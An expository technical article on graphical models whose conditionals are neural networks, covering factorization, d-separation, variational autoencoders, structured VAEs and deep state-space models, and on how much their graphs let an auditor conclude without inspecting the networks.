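# Graphical models whose conditional distributions are neural networks, and how far their structure can be audited

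## What is a graphical model with neural-network conditionals?

A probabilistic graphical model describes how several uncertain quantities depend on one another. It consists of a graph, in which nodes stand for the quantities and arrows show which depend directly on which, and a probability distribution for each node, which gives the form and strength of each dependence. In early models, built as expert systems, a specialist drew the arrows and supplied the numbers. Since the early 1990s, researchers have been replacing the numbers with neural networks so that a computer can fit each distribution to data, and the models now cover images and video. A person can still read the graph, but the networks are harder to interpret. In *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, Kingma and Welling (2019) remark that a complex deep network may "hide" inside each of the distributions.

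Auditing such a system means checking a stated claim about it by examining it, for example the claim that one variable cannot influence another. Because the graph is legible and the networks are not, an auditor needs to know how much can be concluded from the graph without looking inside any network. Four questions are easily confused here, though answering one does not answer the others: what the graph guarantees about the model, whether the extra network that infers causes from data is consistent with the graph, whether a variable labelled "lighting" actually tracks the lighting, and whether the world has the structure that someone drew.

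### The graph and the factorization

Suppose a fixed camera watches a loading bay. The model has four variables: the type of object in view (T), the lighting (L), the image (Y) and the alarm (A). Arrows run from T and L to Y because the image depends on both the object and the lighting. Another arrow runs from T to A because the alarm should respond to the type of object. There is no arrow from L to A.

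The joint distribution of the four variables assigns a probability to every combination of their values (a density, for continuous ones). In principle it answers any question one could put to the model, but nobody wants to write it down whole. The graph breaks it into pieces. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that the connections are arrows and that no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents, and the distribution of a variable given its parents is its conditional. The joint distribution is the product of the conditionals:

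$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

For the camera this gives $p(T)\,p(L)\,p(Y\mid T,L)\,p(A\mid T)$.

The rules of probability alone give a longer product, $p(T)\,p(L\mid T)\,p(Y\mid T,L)\,p(A\mid T,L,Y)$, in which each variable is conditioned on all the earlier ones. This product holds for any four variables. The graph removes T from the distribution of L, and L and Y from the distribution of A. These removals are the graph's only assumptions. A missing arrow rules out a direct dependence, but an arrow only permits one, because the network may ignore that input. The Markov condition justifies the removals in general: each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Monti and Cooper, in *Learning Bayesian belief networks with neural network estimators*, call this condition the essential property of these models.

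### Chains, forks and colliders

X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning Y does not change the distribution of X. The rule for reading such facts off a graph is called d-separation. To apply it, we trace every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether something blocks each path. The arrows at an intermediate node on a path can form only three patterns.

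In a chain, influence passes through a middle node, and knowing that node's value blocks the path. If the alarm in turn causes a phone call to a guard, then T → A → call is a chain. Knowing the object type helps predict the call, but once we know whether the alarm sounded, the object type adds no information about the call.

A fork has a common cause in the middle, as in Y ← T → A. The image Y and the alarm A are related because both depend on the object T. Knowing T blocks this path too.

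A collider, where two arrows meet, behaves the opposite way. It blocks a path by default, and knowing the collider or anything downstream of it opens the path. In T → Y ← L, object type T and lighting L are independent when the image Y is unknown, but become dependent once it is known. Suppose the image shows a dim smudge. Learning that the lighting was excellent makes a dark object more likely, because poor light no longer explains the dimness.

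The auditor wants to know whether lighting can affect the alarm. The only path between them is L → Y ← T → A, which has a collider at Y. The collider blocks the path, so dimmer light does not change how often the model produces an alarm. The path is open for someone who has seen the image but not the object, so for them lighting can carry information about the alarm. The bigger problem in practice is that a camera in use is not given T and has to infer it from Y, which depends on L. A missing arrow in the model may therefore be weak evidence about the alarm in the building.

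### How a network becomes a conditional

A conditional has to give a variable's distribution for every combination of its parents' values. A traditional conditional is a table with one row per combination. In a neural conditional, a network computes the distribution's parameters from the parents' values. Kingma and Welling call these parameters $\eta$ and use them in a standard distribution for the variable.

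What comes out depends on the kind of variable. For a yes-or-no variable such as the alarm, the network ends in a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the result is the probability of "yes". For a variable with k categories it ends in a softmax: it exponentiates k raw scores and divides each by their sum, so that k positive probabilities add up to one. For a continuous variable the usual choice is a Gaussian, and the paper that introduced the variational autoencoder, Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, gives a simple recipe:

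- a hidden layer computes $h=\tanh(W_3z+b_3)$ from the parents z;
- one linear map of h gives the mean, $\mu=W_4h+b_4$;
- another gives the logarithm of the variance, $\log\sigma^2=W_5h+b_5$, and exponentiating it guarantees a positive variance.

In the camera model, the network would take T and L as inputs and output a mean and a variance for every pixel. The network is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from drawing the pixel values afterward.

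For a fixed object type T and lighting level L, the image distribution is a Gaussian with independent pixels, however deep the network is. The distribution becomes complex when we average over the parents, T and L. Kingma and Welling point out that simple conditionals can combine into a distribution over observations with almost arbitrary dependencies.

The saving over a table is large. Neal (1992), in *Connectionist learning of belief networks*, notes that an explicit specification for the i-th binary unit in an ordering needs $2^{i-1}$ parameters, one for each setting of the units before it. A binary node with ten binary parents therefore needs 1,024 numbers. A single sigmoid unit needs ten weights and a bias. A network with one hidden layer (32 units here, an arbitrary size) falls in between:

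| Conditional of a binary node | 10 binary parents | 20 binary parents |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| One sigmoid unit | 11 | 21 |
| Network with 32 hidden units | 385 | 705 |

A table can represent any conditional distribution. A single sigmoid unit needs fewer parameters but is more limited. Each parent adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so the unit cannot express a rule such as "on when exactly one of these two parents is on". A hidden layer removes that restriction but makes the weights harder to interpret. This hardly matters to an auditor when there are ten binary parents, because the auditor can run the network on all 1,024 inputs and write out the table. If a parent is continuous, such as lighting, the auditor cannot list every input.

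Monti and Cooper note that earlier methods treated the parameters for each setting of the parents as independent, while a network uses the same weights and training data for all settings. Training cases with one parent setting therefore affect the probabilities for others, including settings that never occur in the data. To limit this effect on unseen settings, Monti and Cooper added artificial training cases that pushed the network towards equal probabilities for each of them.

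### Latent variables, the posterior and the ELBO

If the data include every variable, the model is straightforward to fit by gradient ascent on the log joint probability, which is a sum with one term per node. Usually the data leave out some variables, such as the lighting in a set of camera images. Variables in the model that are not observed are called latent variables. We write z for the latent variables and x for the observed ones.

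The probability of an observation, $p(x)$, is now hard to compute because it requires a sum or integral of $p(x,z)$ over every possible z. The posterior, the distribution of the latent variables given the observations, is hard to compute for the same reason, since it equals $p(x,z)/p(x)$. Brute force would work with five object types and a single number for the lighting, but not with fifty latent dimensions and a neural decoder (the conditional that generates observations from latent variables).

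A second network, called an inference network, takes x as input and outputs an approximate posterior $q(z\mid x)$, typically as a mean and a standard deviation for each latent coordinate. Older variational methods ran a separate optimization for every data point, whereas an inference network needs one forward pass for each. Sources also call it an encoder, a recognition model or a guide.

Training then rests on an identity that holds for any choice of q:

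$$\log p(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x,z)-\log q(z\mid x)\big]}_{\text{ELBO}}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they agree. Because it is never negative, the other term cannot exceed $\log p(x)$, and so is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The ELBO can be rearranged as a reward for reconstructing x from sampled values of z, minus a penalty for moving $q(z\mid x)$ away from the prior, the distribution of z before any observation.

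For example, let z be a fair coin flip, and let an observation x have probability 0.8 if z is heads and 0.2 if z is tails. Then $p(x)$ is 0.5, its natural logarithm is −0.693, and the true posterior probability of heads is 0.8. If the inference network outputs 0.5 for heads, the ELBO is −0.916, and the gap of 0.223 between it and $\ln p(x)$ equals the divergence. If the network outputs 0.8, the gap is zero.

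Raising the ELBO improves both the model and the inference network, which Kingma and Welling call "two for one". But a low ELBO does not show which of the two needs improvement, because nobody can compute $\log p(x)$.

The ELBO is an average over random draws of z, and gradients do not pass through a random draw. The reparameterization trick solves this by drawing standard noise $\epsilon$ first and setting $z=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$. The randomness then comes from outside the network, so backpropagation can reach $\mu$ and $\sigma$. This works for continuous latent variables. The object type T in the camera model is a category, so if T were latent, the model would need another method, such as summing over the few types.

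The inference network is a separate object with its own weights, which is the main point for an auditor. Kingma and Welling allow it to follow almost any directed graph, and the identity above does not require it to satisfy the independences in the model's graph.

### From belief networks to variational autoencoders

These models draw on two traditions with different goals. Researchers working on directed graphical models, then called belief networks, mostly wanted to represent experts' knowledge and preferred parameters that an expert could interpret. Hinton and Srivastava say in their lecture course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* that neural network researchers did not aim for interpretability or for the sparse connections that make inference easy.

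Neal combined graphical models and neural networks partly by accident, while looking for a faster relative of the Boltzmann machine. A Boltzmann machine is a network of two-valued units with symmetric connections, and training it requires an extra simulation with the data removed. Neal made the connections directed and acyclic, which made the extra simulation unnecessary, and found that he had a belief network whose conditionals were sigmoid units. In his experiments, these sigmoid belief networks could learn significantly faster than the Boltzmann machine. Each conditional is a logistic regression, which is simple compared with later neural networks, but Neal already warned that the units would not necessarily represent propositions "meaningful in human terms".

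In the mid-1990s, Monti and Cooper put fuller neural networks into the nodes and used them to search for the graph itself. They credit Hofmann and Tresp with slightly earlier work that used networks for the conditionals only. Monti and Cooper tested their method on a medical benchmark that models problems under anaesthesia, with 37 variables and 46 arrows. With 3,000 cases, K2, an established table-based method, missed one arrow and added none, while the neural version missed two and added a few. Monti and Cooper judged the accuracy comparable, but the neural version took about three hours of computing per variable, on average, while K2 took about a second. All the variables in the benchmark were discrete, so the test did not cover continuous variables with distributions of unknown shape, for which networks were most promising.

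Models with latent variables still lacked an efficient training method. According to Kingma and Welling, the Helmholtz machine of 1995 was perhaps the first model with a recognition network, but its training procedure, the wake-sleep algorithm, did not optimize a single objective. Their variational autoencoder did, and on images of handwritten digits and faces it converged considerably faster than wake-sleep and reached a better bound in every comparison. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014) arrived at the same bound independently in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*. Their models stack several layers of latent variables, and a network computes each layer from the one above, with Gaussian noise added.

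The plain variational autoencoder has about the smallest graph possible, with a single arrow from z to x. Its training method is general, but an auditor can learn almost nothing from this graph because nearly everything of interest happens inside z or the decoder. Johnson, Duvenaud and colleagues (2016), in *Composing graphical models with neural networks for structured representations and fast inference*, wanted to restore a richer graph. Their example was video of a mouse, where a neuroscientist would like the latent variables to separate into brief, reusable actions such as darting, rearing and grooming, while a neural network models the pixels. Zhao and Linderman (2023), in *Revisiting Structured Variational Autoencoders*, cite many papers that independently combined structured distributions over latent variables with neural networks.

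## How does a structured variational autoencoder work?

In a structured variational autoencoder, simple conditional distributions connect the latent variables to one another, and a neural decoder generates the observations from those variables. Johnson and colleagues' design is unusual because a neural network performs only part of the inference, and a classical algorithm that runs on the graph performs the rest.

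Consider a video with frames $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and one latent vector $z_t$ per frame. With the simplest dynamics, the joint distribution is

$$p(z_{1:T},x_{1:T})=p(z_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid z_t)$$

where $z_{1:T}$ stands for the whole sequence. Each latent vector equals a matrix A times the previous one, plus Gaussian noise. The factor $p(x_t\mid z_t)$ is the decoder.

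### One potential per frame

If the decoder were also linear, the posterior over the latent sequence would be Gaussian and easy to compute exactly. This no longer holds with a neural decoder, because $p(x_t\mid z_t)$, as a function of $z_t$, can have almost any shape. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, the inference network outputs the whole posterior, so for video it must learn how evidence in one frame affects inferences about the next, even though A already contains this information.

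Johnson and colleagues ask less of the network. For each frame it outputs a potential $\psi(z_t;x_t)$, which scores how well each value of $z_t$ fits that frame alone. The potential is a Gaussian bump whose mean and covariance the network computes from the frame. It replaces the decoder in a surrogate target, which Zhao and Linderman write as

$$\tilde p(z_{1:T})\propto p(z_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\prod_{t=1}^{T}\psi(z_t;x_t)$$

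One round of training then has four steps:

1. The inference network reads each frame and outputs its potential.
2. Message passing combines the potentials with the prior into an approximate posterior q over the whole latent sequence.
3. The program draws a latent sequence from q, runs the decoder on it and estimates the ELBO.
4. Automatic differentiation traces the ELBO back through all these steps, and the program adjusts the dynamics, the decoder and the inference network.

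### Why the surrogate has an exact solution

The surrogate is easy to solve because the potentials are conjugate to the prior, which means multiplying the two gives a distribution of the same family as the prior. For example, when we multiply two Gaussians, their precisions (one divided by the variance) add, and the new mean is the average of the old means, weighted by precision.

Suppose each latent vector is a single number, $z_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $z_2$ equals $0.8z_1$ plus noise of variance 0.36. The network takes frame 1 as input and outputs a potential with mean 2 and variance 1. Combining this potential with the prior gives $z_1$ a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. Passing this forward through the dynamics predicts a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.68 for $z_2$. If frame 2 produces a potential with mean 1.5 and the same variance of 0.68, the mean of $z_2$ becomes the average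 of 0.8 and 1.5, which is 1.15. A message back to frame 1 then raises the mean of $z_1$ from 1 to about 1.21.

The Kalman smoother does the same calculation on vectors, in one forward and one backward pass. A video with 1,000 frames and ten latent dimensions per frame has 10,000 unknowns, but the smoother only handles neighbouring vectors together.

The solution is exact for the surrogate, which is not the true posterior. Johnson and colleagues prove that the resulting training objective never exceeds the one obtained by optimizing q directly, and that the two are equal if some setting of the network makes the potentials match the decoder's expected log-probabilities. A Gaussian potential often cannot match them. If two different latent values explain a frame equally well, the true posterior may have two peaks, but a Gaussian has only one.

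Step 4 is the hardest to program. The approximate posterior depends on both the inference network and A, so the gradient has to pass back through the Kalman smoother. For the graphical part of the model, Johnson and colleagues use natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than the raw parameters. To test this, they trained the model on 80 synthetic 50-frame sequences of a dot bouncing across a one-dimensional image. The model learned much faster with natural gradients at an untuned step size of 0.1. Ordinary gradients at 0.1 and 0.05 drove some matrix parameters to invalid values.

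### Three models and what can be read from them

The simplest of Johnson and colleagues' three examples is a warped mixture. The model picks a cluster, draws a latent point from that cluster's Gaussian, and uses the decoder to map the point to the data space, where clusters can have curved shapes. On data arranged in spirals, an ordinary Gaussian mixture failed to find the natural clusters because its clusters had to be ellipses. A neural density model without clusters fitted the data well but gave no grouping. The warped mixture fitted the data well and found the natural clusters. We can read off the probability that a point belongs to each cluster, as well as each cluster's size and position in the latent space. But the shape of a cluster in the data depends on the decoder, as does the reason a given point is assigned to it.

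The second example is the linear model of video described above. The eigenvalues of its transition matrix A describe how fast patterns in the latent vector fade or oscillate. At 30 frames per second, a pattern with eigenvalue 0.9 loses a tenth of its strength per frame and halves in about 0.2 seconds. A pair of complex eigenvalues describes an oscillation, and their angle gives its period. The eigenvalues are more useful to inspect than the individual entries of A, because if we mix the latent coordinates linearly and let the decoder undo the mixing, the entries change but the eigenvalues and the video stay the same.

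Johnson and colleagues fitted this model to depth-camera video of mice filmed from above. They used eight 20-minute recordings, each of a different mouse, for a total of 288,000 frames of 30 by 30 pixels. The latent space had ten dimensions, so A has 100 entries. The decoder had two hidden layers of 200 units each, with more than 220,000 weights and biases for the pixel means alone. The eigenvalues of A may reveal a pattern that lasts two seconds, but only the decoder determines whether that pattern is a turn of the body or something else. Johnson and colleagues inspected the decoder by running it on a regular grid of latent points. The resulting images showed smooth changes in the mouse's posture, which is useful evidence about the decoder's behavior at those points.

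The third example adds a discrete state $s_t$ with its own transition probabilities. Each state has its own linear dynamics:

$$z_t=A_{s_t}z_{t-1}+B_{s_t}u_t$$

where $u_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. For the mouse, each state should correspond to a brief action. An auditor can read which state is most probable in each frame, how long it lasts, which states tend to follow it, and the eigenvalues of its dynamics. What a mouse in that state looks like depends on the decoder again.

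Inference is no longer exact here, even for the surrogate. For models with both discrete and continuous latent variables, Johnson and colleagues approximate the posterior as a product $q(s)\,q(z)$. The algorithm updates each factor in turn, holding the other fixed, until neither changes. This reaches only a local optimum, and the product ignores any remaining posterior dependence between the action and the latent position. The state sequence an auditor sees therefore comes from an approximation, though a more structured one than a free-form network would give.

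With 30 states, the model grouped short stretches of video into recognizable actions. Johnson and colleagues label three of them "start rear", "fall from rear" and "grooming" in their slides. People chose these names after watching clips, since the model outputs only a state number. The evidence is a selection of clips, with no numerical comparison against a human observer's labels. A conference reviewer noticed that the submitted paper showed two of the 30 states and asked whether the others were meaningful too. The published paper shows more states, but not all of them.

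### A separate copy of the graph for inference

Lin, Hubacher and Khan (2018) aim to simplify the method in *Variational Message Passing with Structured Inference Networks*. They object that q is defined only indirectly, as the solution of an inner optimization problem. When that problem has no closed-form solution, the inner updates must run close to convergence in every training round. The method also fails if the graphical part contains a non-conjugate conditional.

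Their inference network is a product of two explicit factors:

$$q(z\mid x)=\frac{1}{\mathcal Z}\Big[\prod_{t}q(z_t\mid f(x_t))\Big]\,q(z\mid\phi)$$

The factor in brackets comes from a neural network f and resembles the potentials above. The other factor has a graph like the prior's but its own parameters $\phi$. For linear dynamics, this means a second transition matrix, $\bar A$, in addition to the model's A. Training is then almost as simple as for an ordinary variational autoencoder, provided the program can sample from the product and differentiate its normalizing constant $\mathcal Z$. Gaussian mixtures and linear dynamics meet both conditions. Switching dynamics do not, so Lin and colleagues use inner updates there instead.

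The separate copy also allows inference with a simpler model than the one that generates the data. Lin and colleagues tested this on a synthetic two-dimensional data set with added outliers. They gave the generative model heavy-tailed clusters, which tolerate outliers but are not conjugate, and kept Gaussian clusters for inference. This combination had a lower error with 70% outliers than the all-Gaussian version had with 10%. For strongly nonlinear dynamics, however, they found that the inference network had to capture the nonlinearity too.

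On the clean version of the same data, which had 5,000 points, the new method converged faster than Johnson and colleagues' and ended at a similar score. The two also performed similarly on the bouncing dot. On data about 392 cars, the new method's clusters corresponded well to the number of cylinders, a label the model was not given. Lin and colleagues did not test Johnson and colleagues' method on the car data because the available code did not perform well on it.

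The simplification makes the system harder to audit. In the original method, the same A governs both the model and the inference, so its eigenvalues describe both. With two copies, A describes the videos that the model would generate, and $\bar A$ helps determine which latent values the system infers from a real video. Training pushes the copies towards compatible answers but doesn't make them equal, so an audit should examine both.

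### The pendulum experiment

By 2023, most researchers who wanted a structured prior paired it with a general-purpose inference network. Zhao and Linderman say this was because backpropagating through message passing was hard to program, and its benefit was unclear when a flexible network could output the posterior directly. In 2016, a reviewer of Johnson and colleagues' paper had asked for a comparison of the two approaches.

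Zhao and Linderman dealt with the programming problem by rewriting the method in JAX, a Python library that compiles and differentiates numerical code. They also made the Kalman smoother parallel. Consecutive linear-Gaussian steps combine into one linear-Gaussian step, and how they are grouped does not affect the result. A computer can therefore combine frames 1 and 2 while it combines frames 3 and 4, then merge the pairs, and so on. With enough processors, 1,000 frames take about ten rounds instead of 1,000. On one graphics card, this made inference nearly ten times as fast as with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. A convolutional network, which uses a fixed window of frames, was slightly faster.

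The first test of whether the structure helps used data generated from random linear systems, where the right answer is known. With 32 latent dimensions, the true model had a log-probability of −1.905. The structured autoencoder reached an ELBO of −2.599, and the best of four rivals reached −4.317. One of the rival recurrent networks could in principle represent the exact posterior, but it apparently failed to learn from limited data the calculation that the Kalman smoother does by design.

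The pendulum experiment was a harder test, because the true dynamics are nonlinear and the model's are linear. The data were 100 noisy videos of a swinging pendulum, each with 100 frames of 24 by 24 pixels. A single frame shows the pendulum's angle but not its angular velocity, so a model can reconstruct every frame without representing velocity. To discourage this, Zhao and Linderman masked a continuous stretch of frames during training, up to 40% of a sequence, and required the model to reconstruct the missing frames. The structured autoencoder handles a missing frame by dropping that frame's potential, so that only the dynamics inform its latent vector. The recurrent networks failed to learn accurate models when heavy masking started early, so they received complete videos for the first 10 to 100 passes through the data.

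The researchers then fitted a linear regression from the inferred latent vectors to the true angle and angular velocity. With two latent dimensions, no model encoded the velocity. With three, only the structured autoencoder did, and the regression explained almost all of the variation in velocity. Yet its ELBO was comparable to those of the two recurrent rivals in this test. Zhao and Linderman report the scores for five latent dimensions with more rivals and say that the pattern is the same at other sizes. Higher, meaning closer to zero, is better:

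| Inference method | ELBO, masks | Forecast, masks | ELBO, no masks | Forecast, no masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured autoencoder | −0.3015 | −0.1558 | −0.2763 | −0.1910 |
| Recurrent, linear links over time | −0.2886 | −0.1717 | −0.2757 | −0.1862 |
| Recurrent, nonlinear links over time | −0.2914 | −0.1783 | −0.2779 | −0.1798 |
| Recurrent, no links over time | −0.2906 | −0.1815 | −0.2761 | −0.1899 |
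| Convolutional, linear links over time | −0.2902 | −0.1719 | −0.2796 | −0.1861 |

The forecast score is the log-probability of later frames given earlier ones. With masks, the structured autoencoder had the best forecasts but the lowest ELBO in the table, so an auditor who ranked the models by ELBO would have put the best forecasting model last.

The scores can mislead because the ELBO combines everything the model does into one total. Most of that total concerns the pixels of observed frames, and the angle is enough to reconstruct those. Velocity matters mainly for predicting what comes next, which contributes little to the total when neighbouring frames are visible. Two models can therefore have similar scores even if only one stores the velocity. Their graphs would not show the difference either, since an arrow from $z_{t-1}$ to $z_t$ allows the latent vector to carry velocity but does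 not require it.

In the columns without masks, the structured autoencoder's forecasts were slightly worse than the other four, although its graph and inference algorithm were unchanged. The good result needed both the algorithm and the masked training, so an auditor cannot expect it from every model of this type.

The regression that exposed the difference can be used only when the true velocities are known, as they were for Zhao and Linderman's simulated pendulum. It also detects only what a linear formula can recover, so it could have missed velocity information that a competing model with three latent dimensions encoded nonlinearly. If so, that model's weaker forecasts suggest that its dynamics made poor use of the information.

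### Why adoption stayed limited

Better software removed only part of the difficulty. Message passing is fast and exact only for certain graphs and conditionals, and many researchers want nonlinear latent dynamics, which break conjugacy. Lin and colleagues said their results were limited to small data sets and found it hard to fit message passing into deep-learning software. Zhao and Linderman used pendulum videos that were also small, and they left comparisons with newer sequence models, such as transformers, to future work.

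Some recent papers keep a graph over the latent variables but learn more of the inference. *RAMP* (2026) names structured variational autoencoders as related work and replaces their fixed message passing with learned messages. A separate neural network computes the messages for each edge. Learned messages can capture more complex relationships between latent variables. The edges still show where messages travel, but an auditor can no longer derive a message from the prior and the potentials.

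*Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026) moves further from the original algorithm. A recurrent network reads the sequence in both directions and outputs the matrices and offsets that link each latent vector to the previous one in the approximate posterior. This posterior has nearly the same form as the recurrent alternative with linear links in the table above. In 2023, Zhao and Linderman knew of no practical use of that alternative.

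The name "structured VAE" does not reliably indicate what a model contains. *Data-Driven Generation of Neutron Star Equations of State Using Variational Autoencoders* (2026) calls its model a "structured VAE" because the latent vector has two parts, an ordinary variational part and a supervised part. Dividing the latent space this way does not by itself give an auditor a transition matrix, cluster assignments or message passing to examine.

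## What independence remains in a deep state-space model?

The linear video model is a state-space model, in which a hidden state changes from step to step and generates an observation at each step. To model nonlinear dynamics, researchers can replace both of its conditional distributions with neural networks without changing the graph. Many then add a recurrent network as a memory. This removes most of the independences among the latent variables, although the usual diagram still looks like a chain.

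### How the present state separates past from future

Girin, Leglaive and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders*, review many sequence models of this type and derive them all from one general product:

$$p(z_{1:T},x_{1:T})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(z_t\mid z_{1:t-1},x_{1:t-1})\,p(x_t\mid z_{1:t},x_{1:t-1})$$

This holds for any latent and observed sequences. A state-space model conditions $z_t$ only on $z_{t-1}$, and $x_t$ only on $z_t$, so it factorizes the same way as the linear video model.

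The main independence is between the past and the future, given the present state $z_t$. No factor contains both an earlier and a later variable, so once $z_t$ is fixed, the product splits into one part for the past and one for the future. D-separation gives the same result, because every path from an earlier variable to a later one passes through $z_t$, which is never a collider on such a path.

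The observations don't have this property. One frame of the pendulum video does not show the velocity, so the frame before it still helps to predict the next one. Past and future are independent only given the latent state. This independence holds by construction in the model, but an auditor can't test it directly on recorded frames because the latent state is unobserved.

### The deep Kalman filter

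Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag (2015), in *Deep Kalman Filters*, turn both conditionals into networks:

$$z_t\sim\mathcal N\big(G(z_{t-1},u_{t-1}),\,S(z_{t-1},u_{t-1})\big),\qquad x_t\sim\Pi\big(F(z_t)\big)$$

Here $u_{t-1}$ is an action taken at the previous step, G, S and F are deep networks, and $\Pi$ is a distribution chosen to suit the data. G and S also take the time elapsed between steps as an input. If G and F are linear and S is constant, the model reduces to the classical Kalman filter. The argument for the separation of past and future does not depend on linearity, so it still applies. As Krishnan and colleagues point out, their model keeps the conditional independences of the Kalman filter.

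"Deep Kalman Filters" fits the model to the health records of 8,000 diabetic and pre-diabetic patients over four and a half years, to estimate the effect of anti-diabetic drugs. The latent vector $z_t$ represents the patient's condition, the observations are diagnoses and lab results, and the actions are treatments. A drug prescribed two years ago can affect the blood sugar that the model predicts for next month, but only through the current state. If an auditor changes the old prescription while holding $z_t$ and all later treatments fixed, the prediction does not change. The auditor can know this without inspecting the neural networks G, S and F.

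The later treatments have to be held fixed because a doctor chooses them partly from the patient's history, so the past can also affect the future through them. Even with this separation, the state may store the old prescription indefinitely, and the graph sets no limit on how long an influence lasts. The guarantee covers only the generative model, since inference networks for sequences often receive fewer inputs than the true posterior requires, as *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) shows.

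### Adding a recurrent network

A random state does not store information reliably for long. If one coordinate has to carry a number forward and each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7 after 50 steps. The model could learn to set the noise to zero for that coordinate, but Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, warn that training may not find this solution.

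Recurrent networks have the opposite weakness. They update a deterministic hidden state at every step, which makes a good memory, but all the randomness has to enter at the output. Chung, Kastner and colleagues (2015), in *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data*, argue that this suits speech badly, because tiny random variations in the output would have to cause large, structured changes in the hidden state. Their variational recurrent neural network, or VRNN, therefore combines a recurrent state h with latent variables:

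$$h_t=f(x_t,z_t,h_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim p(z_t\mid h_{t-1}),\qquad x_t\sim p(x_t\mid z_t,h_{t-1})$$

Since $h_{t-1}$ is a function of all earlier latent variables and observations, the joint distribution is the general product at the start of this section. A graph over the z and x variables has every arrow that time order permits, so it guarantees no conditional independence.

Chung and colleagues also trained a version with the arrows into the latent variables removed, which makes those variables independent of one another before any data are observed. On 300 hours of English from a single speaker, they estimated an average log-likelihood of 9,516 for the full model and 9,188 for this restricted version. The best recurrent network without latent variables scored 7,413. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding latent variables rather than from letting the past influence them. On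 handwriting, the full and restricted versions scored almost the same.

Fraccaro, Sønderby and colleagues (2016), in *Sequential Neural Models with Stochastic Layers*, found a way to add a memory and keep more of the graph. In their stochastic recurrent neural network, or SRNN, the recurrent state $d_t$ never receives the latent variables as input:

$$d_t=f(d_{t-1},u_t),\qquad z_t\sim p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},d_t),\qquad x_t\sim p(x_t\mid z_t,d_t)$$

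When the model generates a sequence, the input $u_t$ can be the previous observation. An auditor with the recorded data can then compute every $d_t$ exactly by running the recurrent network. Given those values, the latent variables form a chain again, in which $z_{t-1}$ separates $z_t$ from all earlier ones. Fraccaro and colleagues used d-separation to work out which inputs the true posterior needs, and built their inference network to take those inputs.

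Their model beat the best earlier results by a large margin on two speech datasets that Chung and colleagues had also used, and was comparable to its competitors on polyphonic music. So a model can have a memory and a partly intact graph without losing accuracy. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graph, because the inference network also used future observations.

### What the recurrent state hides

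The best-known design of this type comes from agents that learn a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to actions. Hafner and colleagues introduced it in an agent called PlaNet, which learns to control simulated robots from images and chooses actions by searching through imagined futures. They named it the recurrent state-space model:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim p(z_t\mid h_t),\qquad x_t\sim p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)$$

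A reward predictor takes $h_t$ and $z_t$ as inputs too. Unlike in the SRNN, the latent variables feed into the recurrent state. If we substitute the formula for h into itself, the third step becomes

$$h_3=f\big(f(h_1,z_1,a_1),z_2,a_2\big)$$

With a fixed starting value $h_1$, the distribution of $z_3$ depends on $z_1$ and $z_2$. By the same substitution, each $z_t$ depends on every earlier $z$ and action.

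A small example shows that $z_1$ can still affect $z_3$ when $z_2$ is known. Let $h_1=0$, let $h_t=0.9h_{t-1}+z_{t-1}$, and let $z_t$ have mean $h_t$. Then $h_3=0.9z_1+z_2$. With $z_2$ fixed at 1, the mean of $z_3$ is 1 if $z_1$ is 0, and 2.8 if $z_1$ is 2. If we know $h_3$, $z_1$ gives no further information about $z_3$.

The pair $(h,z)$ therefore forms a chain, in which the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action. Removing $h$ leaves an arrow from each $z$ to every later $z$, so the graph guarantees no independence among the $z$ variables alone. Over the 50-step sequences that Hafner and colleagues trained on, this gives 1,225 arrows, compared with 49 in a chain.

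Girin and colleagues call a diagram "developed" if it includes deterministic variables such as h, and "compact" if it contains only random ones. They caution that long-range dependences are not directly visible in the developed diagram, and they draw both versions for every model they review. The compact versions differ a good deal:

| Model | What $z_t$ depends on in the compact graph | What separates past from future |
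|---|---|---|
| Deep Kalman filter | $z_{t-1}$ and the last action | $z_t$ |
| VRNN | all earlier z and x | $h_t$ |
| SRNN, with past observations as inputs | $z_{t-1}$ and all earlier x | $z_t$, $d_t$ and $x_t$ |
| Recurrent state-space model | all earlier z and actions | $h_t$ and $z_t$ |

An arrow in the graph permits a dependence but does not guarantee one. In a trained recurrent network, the influence of $z_1$ may fade within a few steps, and an auditor could test this by changing $z_1$ and measuring how the distribution of $z_{50}$ responds. But the result depends on the trained weights, so it can change after the next training run.

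Some useful guarantees survive in the recurrent state-space model. PlaNet's h has 200 numbers and its z has 30, so an auditor who logs these 230 numbers at each step has everything the model carries forward. Hafner and colleagues also made sure that all information about the images passes through the sampled z, so the camera view can affect the memory only through those 30 numbers per step. The full sequences of z and actions determine h, so the generated images are independent of one another given those sequences.

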